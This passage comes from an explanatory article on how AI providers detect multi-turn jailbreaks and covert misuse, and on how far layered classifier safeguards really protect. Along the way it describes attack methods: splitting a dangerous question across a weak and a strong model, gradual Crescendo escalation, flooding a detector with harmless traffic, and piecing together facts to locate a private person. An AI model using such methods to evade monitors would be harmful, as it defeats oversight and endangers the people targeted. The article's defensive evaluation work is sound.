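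Safety summaries would probably not have protected Anna, because the man looking for her shows no distress and never mentions wanting to hurt anyone. OpenAI says it may explore similar methods for biology and cybersecurity, where users can also spread a project over many conversations. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) concludes that when models work alone for hours or days, monitoring individual actions is no longer enough and the monitor has to follow the whole trajectory.

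## Whether seeing more of the conversation improves detection

In experiments, some detectors make fewer mistakes when they get the whole conversation, but at least one does better with a single message at a time. More history would never make an ideal detector worse, because it would use whatever the earlier turns add and ignore the rest, but real detectors don't always manage this.

### Dangerous questions in harmless parts

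In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) tested detectors against an attacker who has two models. The weaker model runs on his own computer and refuses nothing, but lacks the knowledge he needs. The stronger model has that knowledge but refuses dangerous requests. He uses the weaker model to split a dangerous question into innocent-looking parts, sends each part to the stronger model, and uses the weaker model to combine the answers. This resembles what Mishra and colleagues call fragmentation, except that the parts can go into separate conversations.

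Most existing test questions were unsuitable for studying this because weak models could already answer them or strong models did not refuse them. The researchers had GPT-4.1 rewrite multiple-choice questions to be more dangerous, producing 4,800 new ones. They kept a question only if several permissive strong models agreed on the answer, Claude refused it and weak models usually got it wrong. This left fifty biology questions and some on cybersecurity. When asked directly, GPT-5 answered about 1% of the biology questions correctly, because it refused nearly all of them. The best version of the splitting attack raised this to about 51%, while the weak model alone did little better than guessing.

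For the detection test, the harmful prompts were parts of the refused questions, and the harmless ones were parts of the original questions, which strong models answer freely. Both sets covered similar subjects, so a detector could not succeed just by detecting biology. Llama Guard 3 8B, an open safety classifier from Meta, scored each prompt alone and reached an AUROC of 0.60, not much better than guessing. Training it on a fifth of the prompts raised the AUROC to 0.76.

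Brown and colleagues then judged users instead of individual prompts. Each simulated user sent between 10 and 400 prompts. The system scored every prompt, kept the 30 most suspicious in a buffer, and gave those to a model that decided whether the user was harmful. With this buffer, the trained Llama Guard improved from 0.76 to 0.79, and Llama 3 70B, a larger general-purpose model, improved from 0.71 to 0.86.

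The smaller model's gain is surprisingly low. Averaging the scores of just four prompts per user would raise an AUROC of 0.76 to about 0.92 if the scores of harmful and harmless prompts followed bell curves of equal width and the detector's mistakes on different prompts were unrelated. The task in the experiment was harder than this because the harmful users also sent harmless prompts. But the small model probably also made the same mistake on many of a user's prompts, or had trouble using 30 prompts at once.

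The researchers also tried keeping each user's latest prompts, up to about a hundred, regardless of their scores. This worked when half of an attacker's prompts were harmful, but an attacker could defeat it by sending enough harmless prompts to push the harmful ones out. This is harder to do with the buffer, which keeps a harmless prompt only if it looks suspicious. Even so, large amounts of harmless traffic weakened every detector they tried.

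The buffer also depends on the single-prompt scores that history is supposed to improve on. It would keep all eight questions from the man looking for Anna if he had sent fewer than 30 prompts, but if he had sent hundreds, it might well drop the last question, which looks especially innocent on its own.

### A detector that worked best on single messages

Sheta, Deuja and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, found that adding conversation history worsened detection by GradSafe, which uses a model's gradients to identify dangerous prompts. A gradient lists how much a small change to each of the model's parameters, the numbers it learned in training, would affect some result. GradSafe attaches the reply "Sure" to a user's prompt and computes the gradient for that reply. Dangerous prompts tend to produce similar gradients in a small set of safety-related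 parameters. GradSafe stores the average gradient for some known dangerous prompts and scores a new prompt by the cosine similarity between its gradient and the stored average.

The score therefore measures how closely a prompt's effect on the model resembles that of known dangerous prompts, not how harmful the answer would be. GradSafe does not take the answer as input.

To apply this to conversations, the researchers joined each user message to a fixed number of earlier ones, scored the combined text, and took the highest score in the conversation. With one message at a time, this is the same as an ordinary check without memory, since the highest score passes the threshold exactly when some single message does. They tested it on 537 jailbreak conversations written by people and 2,000 conversations of similar length from WildChat. With Llama 3.1 8B as the model, the results were:

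| User messages scored together | AUROC | Attacks caught at a 10% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.81 | 51% |
| 2 | 0.79 | 42% |
| 3 | 0.76 | 40% |
| All | 0.74 | 32% |

Including the conversation history didn't improve detection in long conversations either. When the user had sent at least seven messages, scoring each message separately gave 0.86, and scoring them all together gave 0.74.

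Sheta and colleagues think the cause is dilution, meaning that harmless messages reduce the dangerous message's influence on the total gradient. Suppose the gradient for one dangerous message points in the same direction as the stored one, and three harmless messages add gradients of the same size, each at right angles to all the others. The cosine between the total and the stored gradient falls from 1 to 0.5, and with eight harmless messages it falls to 0.33.

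This is good evidence against joining messages together for this detector on this model, but it doesn't extend much further. On Qwen2.5 7B, joining all the messages worked slightly better, with an AUROC of 0.59 compared with 0.56 for single messages. Both scores are too low for the reversal to matter much in practice, but dilution does not explain it.

The results also depend on which attacks are tested. In 146 of the 537 jailbreaks, the attacker's tactic was a direct request, so one message may have been enough to reveal the attack. The researchers also tested 149 successful attacks by Crescendo, an automated method that starts with innocent questions and leads the model towards harmful content in small steps. On these, GradSafe scored 0.50 with single messages, no better than guessing. With groups of three it scored 0.31, meaning it rated a random harmless conversation as more dangerous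 than a random attack about seven times in ten. The harmful content in these attacks usually appears in the model's replies, which GradSafe does not receive but an exchange classifier would.

### How the test conversations can mislead

GradSafe looked far better when tested with artificial harmless conversations than with real ones. An earlier comparison used 183 conversations that Gemini 2.5 Pro had written about subjects such as cooking, travel and hobbies. With these as the harmless set, GradSafe had an AUROC of 0.98 on groups of three messages, compared with 0.76 with WildChat. The threshold that worked best on the artificial conversations wrongly flagged 9% of them, but it flagged 91% of the WildChat ones. Some of those WildChat conversations contained jailbreak attempts, so not all of the flags were mistakes, but an operator still could not use a detector that flags so many conversations.

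Real people ask odd, emotional and ambiguous questions, and they paste in text that looks like an attack. A detector that has only had to distinguish attacks from straightforward travel questions may have learned to recognise straightforward questions rather than attacks.

Conversation length can mislead in the same way. In CoSafe, counting the user's messages gives a perfect AUROC, while GPT-4o-mini scored 0.66 after reading the full transcripts. That lower score is probably weak evidence against GPT-4o-mini, because many of the negative conversations were direct attacks, which a sensible judge should also rate as harmful.

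Mishra and colleagues removed this advantage by comparing CoSafe's 750 three-message attacks with 132 harmless three-message chats from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations shared by ChatGPT users. The weighted sum of their three signals scored 0.9999 on the original data but 0.08 on the conversations of equal length, meaning it nearly always rated the harmless chat as riskier than the attack. This happened because ordinary chats drift between subjects, which raises the weighted sum's risk score.

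Their own benchmark, CRA-Bench, avoids the problem because all its sessions are the same length and each harmful session is paired with a harmless one on a similar topic. On the 240 test sessions in the first version, the weighted sum scored 0.60 and their small neural network, CRA-Net, scored 0.993. GPT-4o-mini scored a perfect 1.0 from the transcripts, so the sessions contained enough evidence to tell the harmful ones from the harmless ones.

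Making the sessions equal in length did not remove every shortcut. The researchers had generated the sessions from templates, and when they had a language model reword the templates, CRA-Net's score fell to 0.83 because it had partly learned the wording. A variant trained to disregard the type of attack scored 0.92 on both the original and reworded versions, so its result is more credible.

They also trained CRA-Net on two of the three types of attack in the first version and tested it on the third. It scored 1.0 on behavioural conditioning and 0.45 on fragmentation. On aggregation leakage, the pattern in Anna's case, it scored 0.0, which means it rated every harmless session as riskier than every harmful one. The harmless twins were about famous people such as Marie Curie, while the harmful sessions used invented names. The software recognised more names and places in the harmless sessions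 and treated those sessions as more sensitive. An operator who relied on CRA-Net against a type of attack missing from its training could do worse than guessing.

The researchers then tried several detectors on 972 sessions from outside the benchmark. These were the 750 CoSafe attacks, which they describe as human-written, and 222 harmless ShareGPT chats, again with three user messages each:

| Detector | AUROC on the 972 sessions |
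|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 0.695 |
| CRA-Net | 0.919 |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 0.997 |

Llama Guard had scored 0.996 on the artificial sessions in a later version of CRA-Bench, which poorly predicted its performance elsewhere. All three detectors saw the whole session, yet their scores differ by up to 0.30, twice the largest gain that either detector got from conversation history in the experiment by Brown and colleagues. An operator may therefore improve detection more by choosing a better detector than by showing a weak one more of the conversation.

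These figures need some caution. The attacks and the harmless chats came from different collections, so a detector could succeed partly by noticing differences in subject or style. According to the same table, Qwen3Guard would also flag every harmless session at a threshold low enough to catch 90% of the attacks. A detector that did this could not have an AUROC above 0.95, so one of the two figures must be wrong.

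CRA-Net's score of 0.919 also doesn't reflect how few attacks it caught with the threshold set on artificial sessions. At that threshold, it caught only 21% of the attacks and wrongly flagged 1.8% of the harmless chats. AUROC measures how well a detector ranks sessions, and CRA-Net ranked the new ones quite well, but most of the attacks scored below the old threshold.

### Longer conversations and earlier alarms

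In *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations*, Hu, Salih and colleagues (2026) built a detector for conversations longer than eight turns. It first turns each message into a short numerical summary. A second network then compares the summaries of the latest 24 messages, and can also look back at particular words in any of those messages.

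In a test on 14,038 conversations of between 2 and 102 messages, the new detector caught 92.1% of the jailbreaks, with a false positive rate of 2.8%. Claude Opus 4.7 caught 78.3%, with a false positive rate of 5.8%. This isn't a fair comparison of the designs, because the new detector was trained on nearly 99,000 labelled conversations, many with the same kinds of attack as the test.

A better comparison keeps the same message encoder but replaces the second network with an average of the summaries. That version caught only 75.6% of the jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 4.6% of the harmless conversations. It received the same messages, but an average gives a dangerous message no more weight than any other, and some of the test attacks consist of one harmful message in a long, otherwise innocent conversation.

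Hu and colleagues define an early alarm as the first message at which the risk score passes the threshold, but they report results only for decisions on whole conversations. Their figures therefore don't show how early the alarm would fire. This matters for Anna because a correct verdict after turn 8 comes too late.

Mishra and colleagues report that, on the first version of CRA-Bench, CRA-Net raised the alarm an average of 1.8 turns before the end of a harmful eight-turn session. In Anna's case, that would be around turn 6, after the user had learned about the school and its catchment area but before he had the list of streets.

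Yan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDream*, measured timing against the turn when the model first gave a harmful answer. Their detector gives each turn a risk score and adds up the evidence with a method called CUSUM, short for cumulative sum:

*G*ₜ = max(0, *G*ₜ₋₁ + *Λ*ₜ − *κ*)

Here *Λ*ₜ is the turn's risk score on the logit scale, *κ* is the average score for harmless conversations, and *G*ₜ is the running total, which can't fall below zero. Suppose a typical harmless turn has a risk of 0.1 and the alarm goes off at a total of 4. If four turns in a row have risks of 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.3, the total rises to 0.8, 1.6, 3.0 and 4.3, so the alarm goes off at the fourth turn even though no single turn looked very risky. If a turn with a risk of 0.2 is followed by one with a risk of 0.05, the total falls back almost to zero.

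When the total is high but below the alarm level, SafeDream also simulates three more turns, once with typical attack messages and once with harmless ones. If the attack messages raise the total much more than the harmless ones do, SafeDream sounds the alarm early. The researchers found that this simulation accounted for most of the early warning, while CUSUM mainly reduced false alarms.

On three collections of jailbreaks, SafeDream gave its warning an average of 1.06 to 1.20 turns before the first harmful answer. Five classifiers that judged each turn alone gave theirs an average of 0.07 to 0.89 turns after it. SafeDream also raised false alarms in fewer harmless conversations, 7% to 8% compared with 12% to 24% for the classifiers. The harmless conversations covered the same topics as the attacks, so SafeDream could not tell them apart by topic. But it was trained on other conversations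 from the same collections, which probably helped.

An earlier warning matters more when the harm builds up across many answers, as with Anna, because each turn of warning keeps another fact from the user. If the harm is a single dangerous answer, an alarm on the message that requests it is early enough to block it, so earlier warning is useful but not necessary.

### Why the results conflict

The most useful experiments test the same detector with less history and then with more. Qiu and Li (2026) did this with two detectors in *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures*. One compares a text with groups of known harmful and harmless examples and classifies it by which kind it is closer to. The other is an ordinary classifier that uses the same numerical representation of the text. The table compares their results with those of the other two studies.

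| Study | Detector | Less history | More history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brown and colleagues | Llama Guard 3 8B, after training | One prompt: AUROC 0.76 | A user's 30 most suspicious prompts: 0.79 |
| Brown and colleagues | Llama 3 70B | One prompt: AUROC 0.71 | A user's 30 most suspicious prompts: 0.86 |
| Sheta and colleagues | GradSafe on Llama 3.1 8B | One message: AUROC 0.81 | All user messages: 0.74 |
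| Sheta and colleagues | GradSafe on Qwen2.5 7B | One message: AUROC 0.56 | All user messages: 0.59 |
| Qiu and Li | Nearest group of examples | Current message: 77% correct | All user messages so far: 89% correct |
| Qiu and Li | Ordinary classifier | Current message: 63% correct | All user messages so far: 63% correct |

The disagreement arises partly from whether the evidence of harm is in one message or spread across several. The attacks in Qiu and Li's test replace dangerous words with harmless ones according to a code, and spread the instructions over several messages. A coded message is hard to interpret without the messages that explain the code, so the conversation history should help. Including it cut the first detector's false positive rate from 51% to 22% and slightly reduced the share of attacks it missed. If a single message reveals the attacker's intent, as a direct request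 may, the rest of the conversation adds little. *SoK* (2026), a survey of multi-turn jailbreaks, similarly argues that the way an attacker organises his intent determines how much a monitor must observe. Some attacks require it to see the whole dialogue, and others require it to link separate sessions.

How a system selects or compresses history matters at least as much. *LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) tested 15 configurations of safety classifiers on short harmful passages hidden in harmless text from Wikipedia. On average, the classifiers caught 73% of the passages in texts of about 250 words, 61% at 1,000 words and 23% at 32,000. Over the same range, the detection rate fell by 51 points when the filler was harmless but by 18 points when it consisted of copies of the harmful passage, so most of the loss came from dilution by harmless text rather than from length itself.

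In a further test with six classifiers, removing everything except the harmful passage raised the detection rate from 48% to 70%. Keeping only an equal amount of random harmless text lowered it to 24%, so shortening the text helps only if the harmful passage is kept. *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input* (2025) found that general-purpose language models also became worse at picking out harmful sentences as the number of harmless ones grew.

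Chen and colleagues improved detection by dividing long texts into chunks and checking each one. That works when a single passage contains the harm, but it could put the questions about Anna in different chunks and lose the connection between them. In her case, a system needs to drop the irrelevant text and keep the scattered facts together. A buffer of suspicious prompts, a graph of disclosed facts and OpenAI's safety summaries are all attempts at this, but each can fail by leaving out a crucial fact.

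A stronger detector can make better use of the same history. Llama 3 70B did worse than the trained Llama Guard on single prompts but better once both had the buffer. Detectors also vary widely in how well they resist dilution. In the longest texts from Chen and colleagues, OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard caught 69% of the harmful passages, down from 84% in the shortest. WildGuard, another open classifier, fell from 86% to almost zero, partly because it often stopped giving a usable verdict. An operator therefore has to test the effect of adding history with the detector it will use, on realistic harmless conversations, since a gain measured with one model may disappear with another.

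The operator also has to choose a threshold that suits the amount of text the detector will receive. Qiu and Li set their ordinary classifier's threshold on complete prompts, and it wrongly flagged only about 11% of harmless cases in that form. When it received the same material one message at a time, it flagged every conversation, harmless or not. Adding the earlier messages made no difference, because the threshold was already wrong for the first message.

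Even a detector without memory needs adjusting for conversation length. If it wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages, and its mistakes are independent, it will interrupt 2% of two-message conversations but 18% of twenty-message ones. A running total of disclosed facts has a similar problem because it can only rise. A long, innocent conversation about a family reunion may mention dozens of names, addresses and schools. Sheta and colleagues recommend thresholds that account for length and are set using the operator's own harmless traffic.

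## How much protection several imperfect checks give together

*TRACE* (2026) compared 18 safety classifiers. One of the more balanced ones missed 9.6% of harmful prompts and wrongly flagged 9.1% of harmless ones. Operators often respond to such error rates by running several checks, hoping that one will catch what another misses.

Suppose two checks each miss 10% of harmful messages, and the system blocks a message if either check flags it. Of 1,000 harmful messages, the first check misses 100. If the second check's mistakes are unrelated to the first's, it misses 10 of those 100, so 1% of the harmful messages get through. But the messages the first check missed may be unusually hard to recognise. If the second check misses 60 of them, 6% get through. Its overall miss rate is still 10% if it misses 40 of the other 900.

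A third check would cut the 1% to 0.1% if it also missed 10% and its mistakes were unrelated too. If it missed 60% of whatever reached it, it would only cut the 6% to 3.6%.

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the exact formula for two checks that read the same message:

*P*(both miss) = *p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ* × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) × *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two miss rates, and *ρ* is the correlation between the misses, which is 0 if they are unrelated. With both miss rates at 10%, the formula reduces to 0.01 + 0.09*ρ*. The 6% in the example corresponds to a correlation of about 0.56. Even a correlation of 0.2, which most people would call weak, gives 2.8%, nearly three times the 1% for unrelated misses. A second check still helps whenever it catches anything the first one missed, but people who multiply the two miss rates can badly overestimate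 how much it helps.

### The same check at every turn

Similar arithmetic applies when one check runs repeatedly. Suppose it catches 30% of harmful turns, and a user needs five harmful turns to get what he wants. If the check's chance of missing a turn is independent of its earlier misses, he passes all five with probability 0.7⁵, or about 17%, so the check catches about 83% of such attempts. If the check fails for the same reason every time, anyone who passes the first turn passes the other four, and the check still catches only 30% of attempts.

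Most real checks probably fall between the two. If half of users write in English, where the check catches 60% of harmful turns, and half write in a language where it catches none, it catches 30% of harmful turns overall, as before. Over five turns, it stops 99% of the English attempts and none of the others, or about half of the total, and more turns cannot raise that above half.

### Measured overlap

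Cunningham and colleagues measured how similarly their detectors ranked about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attacks. Their probe, which reads the chatbot's internal activations, agreed less with a separate classifier than two separate classifiers agreed with each other. All the detectors had learned from much the same data, so the difference probably comes from what they read. Combining the probe with a small classifier also stopped more attacks than combining two separate classifiers, and it used less compute. Combining the two separate classifiers helped only modestly.

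This is good evidence for combining different kinds of checks, with two reservations. The researchers chose the weights for each combination on the same attacks they used to score it, though equal weights did nearly as well for the probe and the classifier. They also compared rankings across all the exchanges, so the result does not give the correlation between misses used in the formula.

Majhi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?*, built GuardChain, a cascade with three stages: a list of suspicious text patterns, a low-compute classifier that uses word and letter frequencies, and a small neural network called Mamba-130M. On 5,924 test prompts, only 23% of the errors made by a frequency-based classifier and by Mamba overlapped, and the researchers concluded that the two fail on different inputs.

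That conclusion is too generous, because a 23% overlap in errors is far from independence. Each detector was wrong on only about 4% of the prompts, so unrelated errors would rarely coincide. Their accuracy figures imply about 225 errors for the frequency-based classifier and 249 for Mamba. If the 23% is a share of all the prompts that at least one of them got wrong, both were wrong on about 89, whereas unrelated errors would have coincided on nine or ten. On that reading, Mamba was wrong on about 40% of the prompts that the frequency-based classifier got wrong, compared with 4% of prompts in general. A second detector that corrects the other 60% is still well worth having.

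### A cascade can waste its best check

The test behind the 23% also used familiar material, since the training and test prompts were random samples from the same nine collections. Majhi and colleagues then tested GuardChain on 3,196 attacks from five collections they had kept out of the low-compute classifier's training. The first two stages labelled 2,307 of these attacks (72%) harmless.

GuardChain sends a prompt on to Mamba only if the cheap classifier is unsure, meaning that its score is within 0.15 of the midpoint. The cheap classifier had never met much of the vocabulary in the new attacks, so it was often wrong and confident at once. The researchers describe all 2,307 attacks as bypassing Mamba. By their own figures, though, Mamba recovered 397 of them, so the share that escaped the complete system was closer to 60%. On its own, Mamba caught 97.5% of the attacks. (It also flagged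 about 40 of the 100 harmless prompts in that test, so it was far from perfect.)

If either check can block a message, a good second check can make up for a bad first one. In a cascade, it can do so only for the messages it receives, so Mamba's skill made no difference to the rest. An operator can reduce the problem by widening the range of scores that count as unsure, which costs more, or by sending a random sample of confidently approved messages to the second check to see what the first one misses.

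Adding a stage can even make detection worse. On familiar prompts, the lightweight classifier alone had an F1 score of 0.968. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a detector catches most attacks and raises few false alarms. The complete system scored 0.911, presumably because the pattern list decided 18% of the prompts before they reached either of the better detectors.

### Seven safeguards tested as one system

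Alotaibi and Ahmed tested a larger stack, with seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, an open model from 2023 with weak safety training. They searched automatically for prompts that would get the model to answer 100 harmful requests. With no safeguards, 74% of attempts succeeded. A safety classifier with eight billion parameters cut this to 3%. A safeguard that takes a vote over several altered copies of the prompt cut it to 65%. With each of the other five, the rate was between 72% and 75%, which the researchers could not distinguish from the rate with no safeguards.

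Because the large classifier provided nearly all the protection, they also tested the other six without it. The first row of the table is calculated from their figures, and the other rows are their results.

| Six safeguards, without the large classifier | Attempts that succeed |
|---|---|
| Multiplying the six separate success rates | 14% |
| Counting requests that got past all six in separate tests | 47% |
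| Attacking all six together | 57% |
| Attacking the strongest one alone | 65% |

Multiplying gives a figure that is far too low because it counts each useless safeguard as stopping a quarter of the attempts, when those attempts would have failed with no safeguard there. The second method avoids this mistake but still overstates how much protection the safeguards give together. Luck is probably part of the reason. The search does not succeed on the same requests every time, so it fails on some requests by chance in one of the six tests, and those requests then count as protected. This happens even with no safeguards. Two runs against the model alone each succeeded on about 74% of requests, but the correlation between them implies that both succeeded on only about 67%. If the two runs were treated as tests of different safeguards, layering would appear to have helped.

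That may have happened with pairs of safeguards. For four pairs, the separate tests predicted that 59% to 67% of attacks would succeed. When the researchers attacked each pair as a unit, 66% to 76% succeeded, and no pair did better than its stronger member alone.

The safeguards tended to fail on the same requests, and the correlation between failures averaged 0.585 across pairs when the large classifier was left out. Much of this arose because some harmful requests are easier to get answered than others, rather than because the safeguards shared blind spots. Even two runs against the model with no safeguards had a correlation of 0.62, and allowing for differences between requests removed 71% of the average correlation. On Llama-2-7b-chat, which refuses much more readily, it removed only 34%. An operator whose checks fail together may therefore need to improve the model's own refusals, since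 replacing one detector with a more unusual one would not make the model refuse the requests it answers easily.

The safeguards did add up in one respect, the refusal of harmless requests. Of 100 harmless prompts written as counterparts to the harmful ones, 60 were refused by at least one of the seven safeguards when each was tested alone. The combined system refused 83, including 23 that no safeguard had refused by itself. Two of the safeguards change how the model generates its answer, so in the combined system the others were working with a different system from the one they were tested on alone.

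The experiment was limited to small, old models, and the researchers set most of the detectors to flag only 1% of ordinary instructions, which made these detectors easy to pass. It also included only one strong detector, so it could not show how much a second would add. With all seven safeguards running, 2.3% of attempts succeeded, compared with 3.0% for the large classifier alone, a difference too small to be meaningful. The results are a good reason not to judge a system by how many checks it has.

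### When someone is looking for the failures

Figures for how often checks miss the same messages usually come from a fixed set of test messages. A person who wants a forbidden answer can make many attempts and learn from each refusal, so they will tend to find the kinds of messages that all the checks handle poorly, even if such messages are rare.

If the two checks from the start of this section make unrelated mistakes, 1% of harmful messages pass both. Someone who tried different messages at random would then need about 300 attempts for a 95% chance of at least one success. With the heavier overlap, where 6% pass both, they would need about 50. Making the checks independent is useful because it requires about six times as many attempts, but success still isn't unlikely for someone patient. Someone who learned from earlier attempts would need fewer in both cases.

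A safeguard's results on ordinary harmful requests can be useless for predicting how it will perform against a deliberate search for prompts that get past it. One of the seven safeguards, a probe reading a middle layer of Vicuna, blocked 89% of plain harmful requests but none of the prompts that the search produced. Another safeguard blocked every prompt from one type of attack and none from another. Even the large classifier, which let through only 3% in the first search, let through 19% when Alotaibi and Ahmed used a different method with a thirtieth of the effort. They conclude that a safeguard's strength and its overlap with other safeguards depend partly on the attacker and the protected model.

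The exchanges that Cunningham and colleagues used are better evidence than ordinary prompts, because real people wrote them to get past safeguards. But those people were attacking earlier systems, so they had no reason to look for text that would fool the probe and the classifier at once. The later bounty campaign is stronger evidence on this point because it directly tested attacks against the combined system.

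Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, calculate a minimum expected loss. If a fraction *α* of uses are hostile, each hostile use succeeds with probability *σ*, and each success does at least *λ* of harm, the average loss per use is at least *α* × *σ* × *λ*. For example, if one use in a million is hostile, one hostile use in ten succeeds, and each success does $10 million of damage, the average loss is at least $1 per use, even if the check makes no mistakes on the other uses.

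### Is the whole stack always running?

Anderson required a reference monitor to run on every access, to resist tampering and to be small enough to verify. Extra layers help little with any of these requirements.

The effect of coverage is the simplest to calculate. If two checks with unrelated mistakes together miss 1% of harmful messages, but 5% of those messages arrive through a product where the operator has not switched the checks on, about 6% get through. That cancels the benefit of independence in the first example. Adding a third check to the same products would barely change the figure. Attackers also have good reason to prefer the unprotected product, so the true figure could be much higher.

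A recent election test shows how hard it can be for outsiders to know which safeguards are running. Gardner (2026) announced the study in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, and McQue (2026) covered it for NPR in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned the study, which examined 151,872 answers from seven AI services. In the October data, 13.9% of answers about how to vote were wrong or out of date. For Claude, it was about one in three.

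*AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) summarizes the NPR report and includes Anthropic's reply. The company said some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active because the researchers had done part of their work through its API, the interface developers use. The nonprofit answered that it had compared Claude's API and web responses and found them similar.

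If the nonprofit is right, missing safeguards probably don't explain the errors. The test also doesn't measure how well Anthropic's classifiers work, because getting a registration deadline right is a different task from blocking dangerous content. But Anthropic's reply does indicate that a safeguard on its website may be missing from another company's product built on the same model. Proof News' *Leading AI Companies OpenAI and Anthropic Are Not Keeping Their Election Promises* describes an earlier case, in which Anthropic said that its election safeguards would come to the Claude chatbot first and that it hoped to improve the API version later. Introducing a safeguard gradually is reasonable, but the safeguard fails Anderson's test until the launch is complete.

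### Can the user influence the checks?

Anderson's monitor compared each request with a list that the user could not edit. A safety classifier instead has to interpret text, much of it written by the user it is checking.

In *When Guardrails Aren't Enough*, a 2025 talk at the Black Hat security conference, Brauchler argued that developers should trust a language model only as far as they trust its least trusted input. He applied this to "watchdog" models too, since the same untrusted text reaches them. On this view, a user can also try to mislead a second classifier that reads their message. A probe is harder to mislead because the user cannot see the activations it reads, but the model still computes those activations from the user's text.

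Some checks depend much less on wording. Software can count an account's requests, or verify that its owner signed in with a hardware key, without interpreting any text. These checks reveal little about content, so they can't replace a classifier, but they are good candidates for an extra layer because clever wording won't bypass them.

### What no output check can guarantee

Anderson's third requirement was that people should be able to verify the monitor completely. Testing can't completely verify a classifier, and Amer and colleagues prove that for some policies complete verification is impossible.

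In the paper's model, a policy is a fixed set of forbidden texts. A guard is a program that receives a prompt and an output and always answers "block" or "pass". It is perfect if it blocks every forbidden output and passes every permitted one. If the language model could produce any finite text, a perfect guard exists if and only if the policy is decidable, meaning that some algorithm can always work out whether a given text is forbidden.

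A policy has a perfect guard exactly when it is decidable, meaning that an algorithm can determine whether any given text is forbidden. Such an algorithm would itself be a perfect guard. Conversely, suppose a perfect guard exists and someone wants to know whether a certain text is forbidden. They can search through all possible prompts and random choices until they find a combination that makes the model produce that text, and then run the guard on it. The search always ends because the model can produce every text, and the guard's answer shows whether the text is forbidden.

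A program can always tell whether a text complies with many simple policies, such as a ban on a fixed list of phrases. But no program can perfectly enforce a policy that forbids any computer program that would ever delete a certain file. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Given any program, we can write a new one that first simulates it, without touching any files, and then deletes the file. The new program deletes the file exactly when the original would have stopped, so a perfect check for file-deleting programs would solve Turing's problem.

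For an undecidable policy, every guard is wrong about infinitely many texts. If a guard were wrong about only finitely many, adding a list of corrections would make it perfect. The theorem also covers layered guards, because a program that runs ten guards and blocks a text if any of them flags it is itself a guard.

The theorem has less force for real chatbots than the paper's title may suggest:

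- Real answers have a maximum length. There are then only finitely many possible outputs, and a perfect guard exists in principle, if only as an unimaginably long list of forbidden texts. Nobody has a general method for producing that list.
- "Wrong about infinitely many texts" gives no error rate. All the mistakes could be in texts that no chatbot will ever write. In fact, Amer and colleagues show that for any fixed pattern of use there is a guard that blocks everything forbidden and hardly ever blocks a permitted answer. It approves the permitted texts among those that make up nearly all of the use, and blocks everything else. Again, they prove that it exists without offering a general way to build it.
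- One version of the result concerns texts that lead their reader to do harm, but it assumes a reader who follows any instructions exactly, with unlimited time and memory. The authors are careful not to present it as a theorem about persuading people.
- A real operator rarely has a precise set of forbidden texts. "Do not help people find private individuals" leaves a great deal to judgement, so the operator has a problem before decidability comes into it.

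The analysis also leaves out harm from combining several permitted outputs, so it has no direct bearing on the eight answers about Anna.

Perfect enforcement is still possible for some actions. If an AI agent can delete files only by calling one particular command, a monitor can block every call to that command without predicting anything. This requires the operator to specify the forbidden actions, and the monitor to observe every action and be able to stop it. For a chatbot that only writes text, delivering the text may be the harmful act, in which case the monitor has to judge the text.

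They also show that if a policy forbids infinitely many texts, no algorithm can tell, for every possible guard, whether that guard blocks them all. Engineers can still prove that a particular guard works, as they have with some small operating-system kernels, so Anderson's advice to keep the monitor small still makes sense. But a short program that enforces a list of banned phrases might pass his test easily and protect almost nobody. Where exact enforcement is impossible, Amer and colleagues recommend that a policy specify the error rate it tolerates, the conditions of use and the adversary. A classifier stack can meet such a requirement, and testers can check whether it does.

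### How far to rely on a stack

Brauchler regards guardrails as statistical aids that should supplement firmer controls. One of his slides reads, "Every guardrail can and will be bypassed". He imagines a history of the web in which developers in 1991 invent a filter to put in front of websites and keep relying on it as the web grows, while the sites behind it stay vulnerable. He thinks developers have approached AI the same way. He would rather limit what a model can do. A model that has just read a stranger's web page should lose access to sensitive tools, and a model acting for a customer should have only that customer's permissions.

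This is good advice for agents, where there is an action to withhold. It helps less with a chatbot that could explain how to make a weapon, because the dangerous information is already in the model and reaches the user as text. Developers can impose firmer controls by removing the information during training or restricting who may use the model, but both have drawbacks for legitimate users. An operator that wants to offer a capable model to the public therefore has to rely partly on statistical checks.

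Those checks can still make an attacker's work much harder. The attackers whom Anthropic invited to test its final system found one high-risk vulnerability in about 1,736 hours. With only one success, the average time to find such a vulnerability is very uncertain and could plausibly be as low as 300 hours. Even 300 hours would stop nearly everyone acting on a whim, but not a well-funded group. Once someone publishes a method, others can use it without searching for their own until the operator fixes the weakness.

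The value of this protection depends on the kind of harm. If the combined checks stop 94% of the people trying to find someone like Anna, most of the people they were looking for are safer, and each further improvement protects a few more. With a weapon that could kill thousands, one success in a hundred attempts may be a disaster, so the operator needs another barrier that does not depend on the same classifiers being right.

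## What repeated checking costs in computing, false alarms and privacy

A check that runs at every turn has more chances to raise a false alarm than one that runs once per conversation. Suppose a check wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless turns and its mistakes are independent. A harmless 40-turn conversation then has a 0.999⁴⁰ chance, or about 96.1%, of passing without a false alarm. The check therefore interrupts about 3.9% of such conversations, and someone who has one every working day will get a false alarm about ten times a year. If the same check ran once per conversation, that person would get one about every four years.

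### Why the same people keep getting flagged

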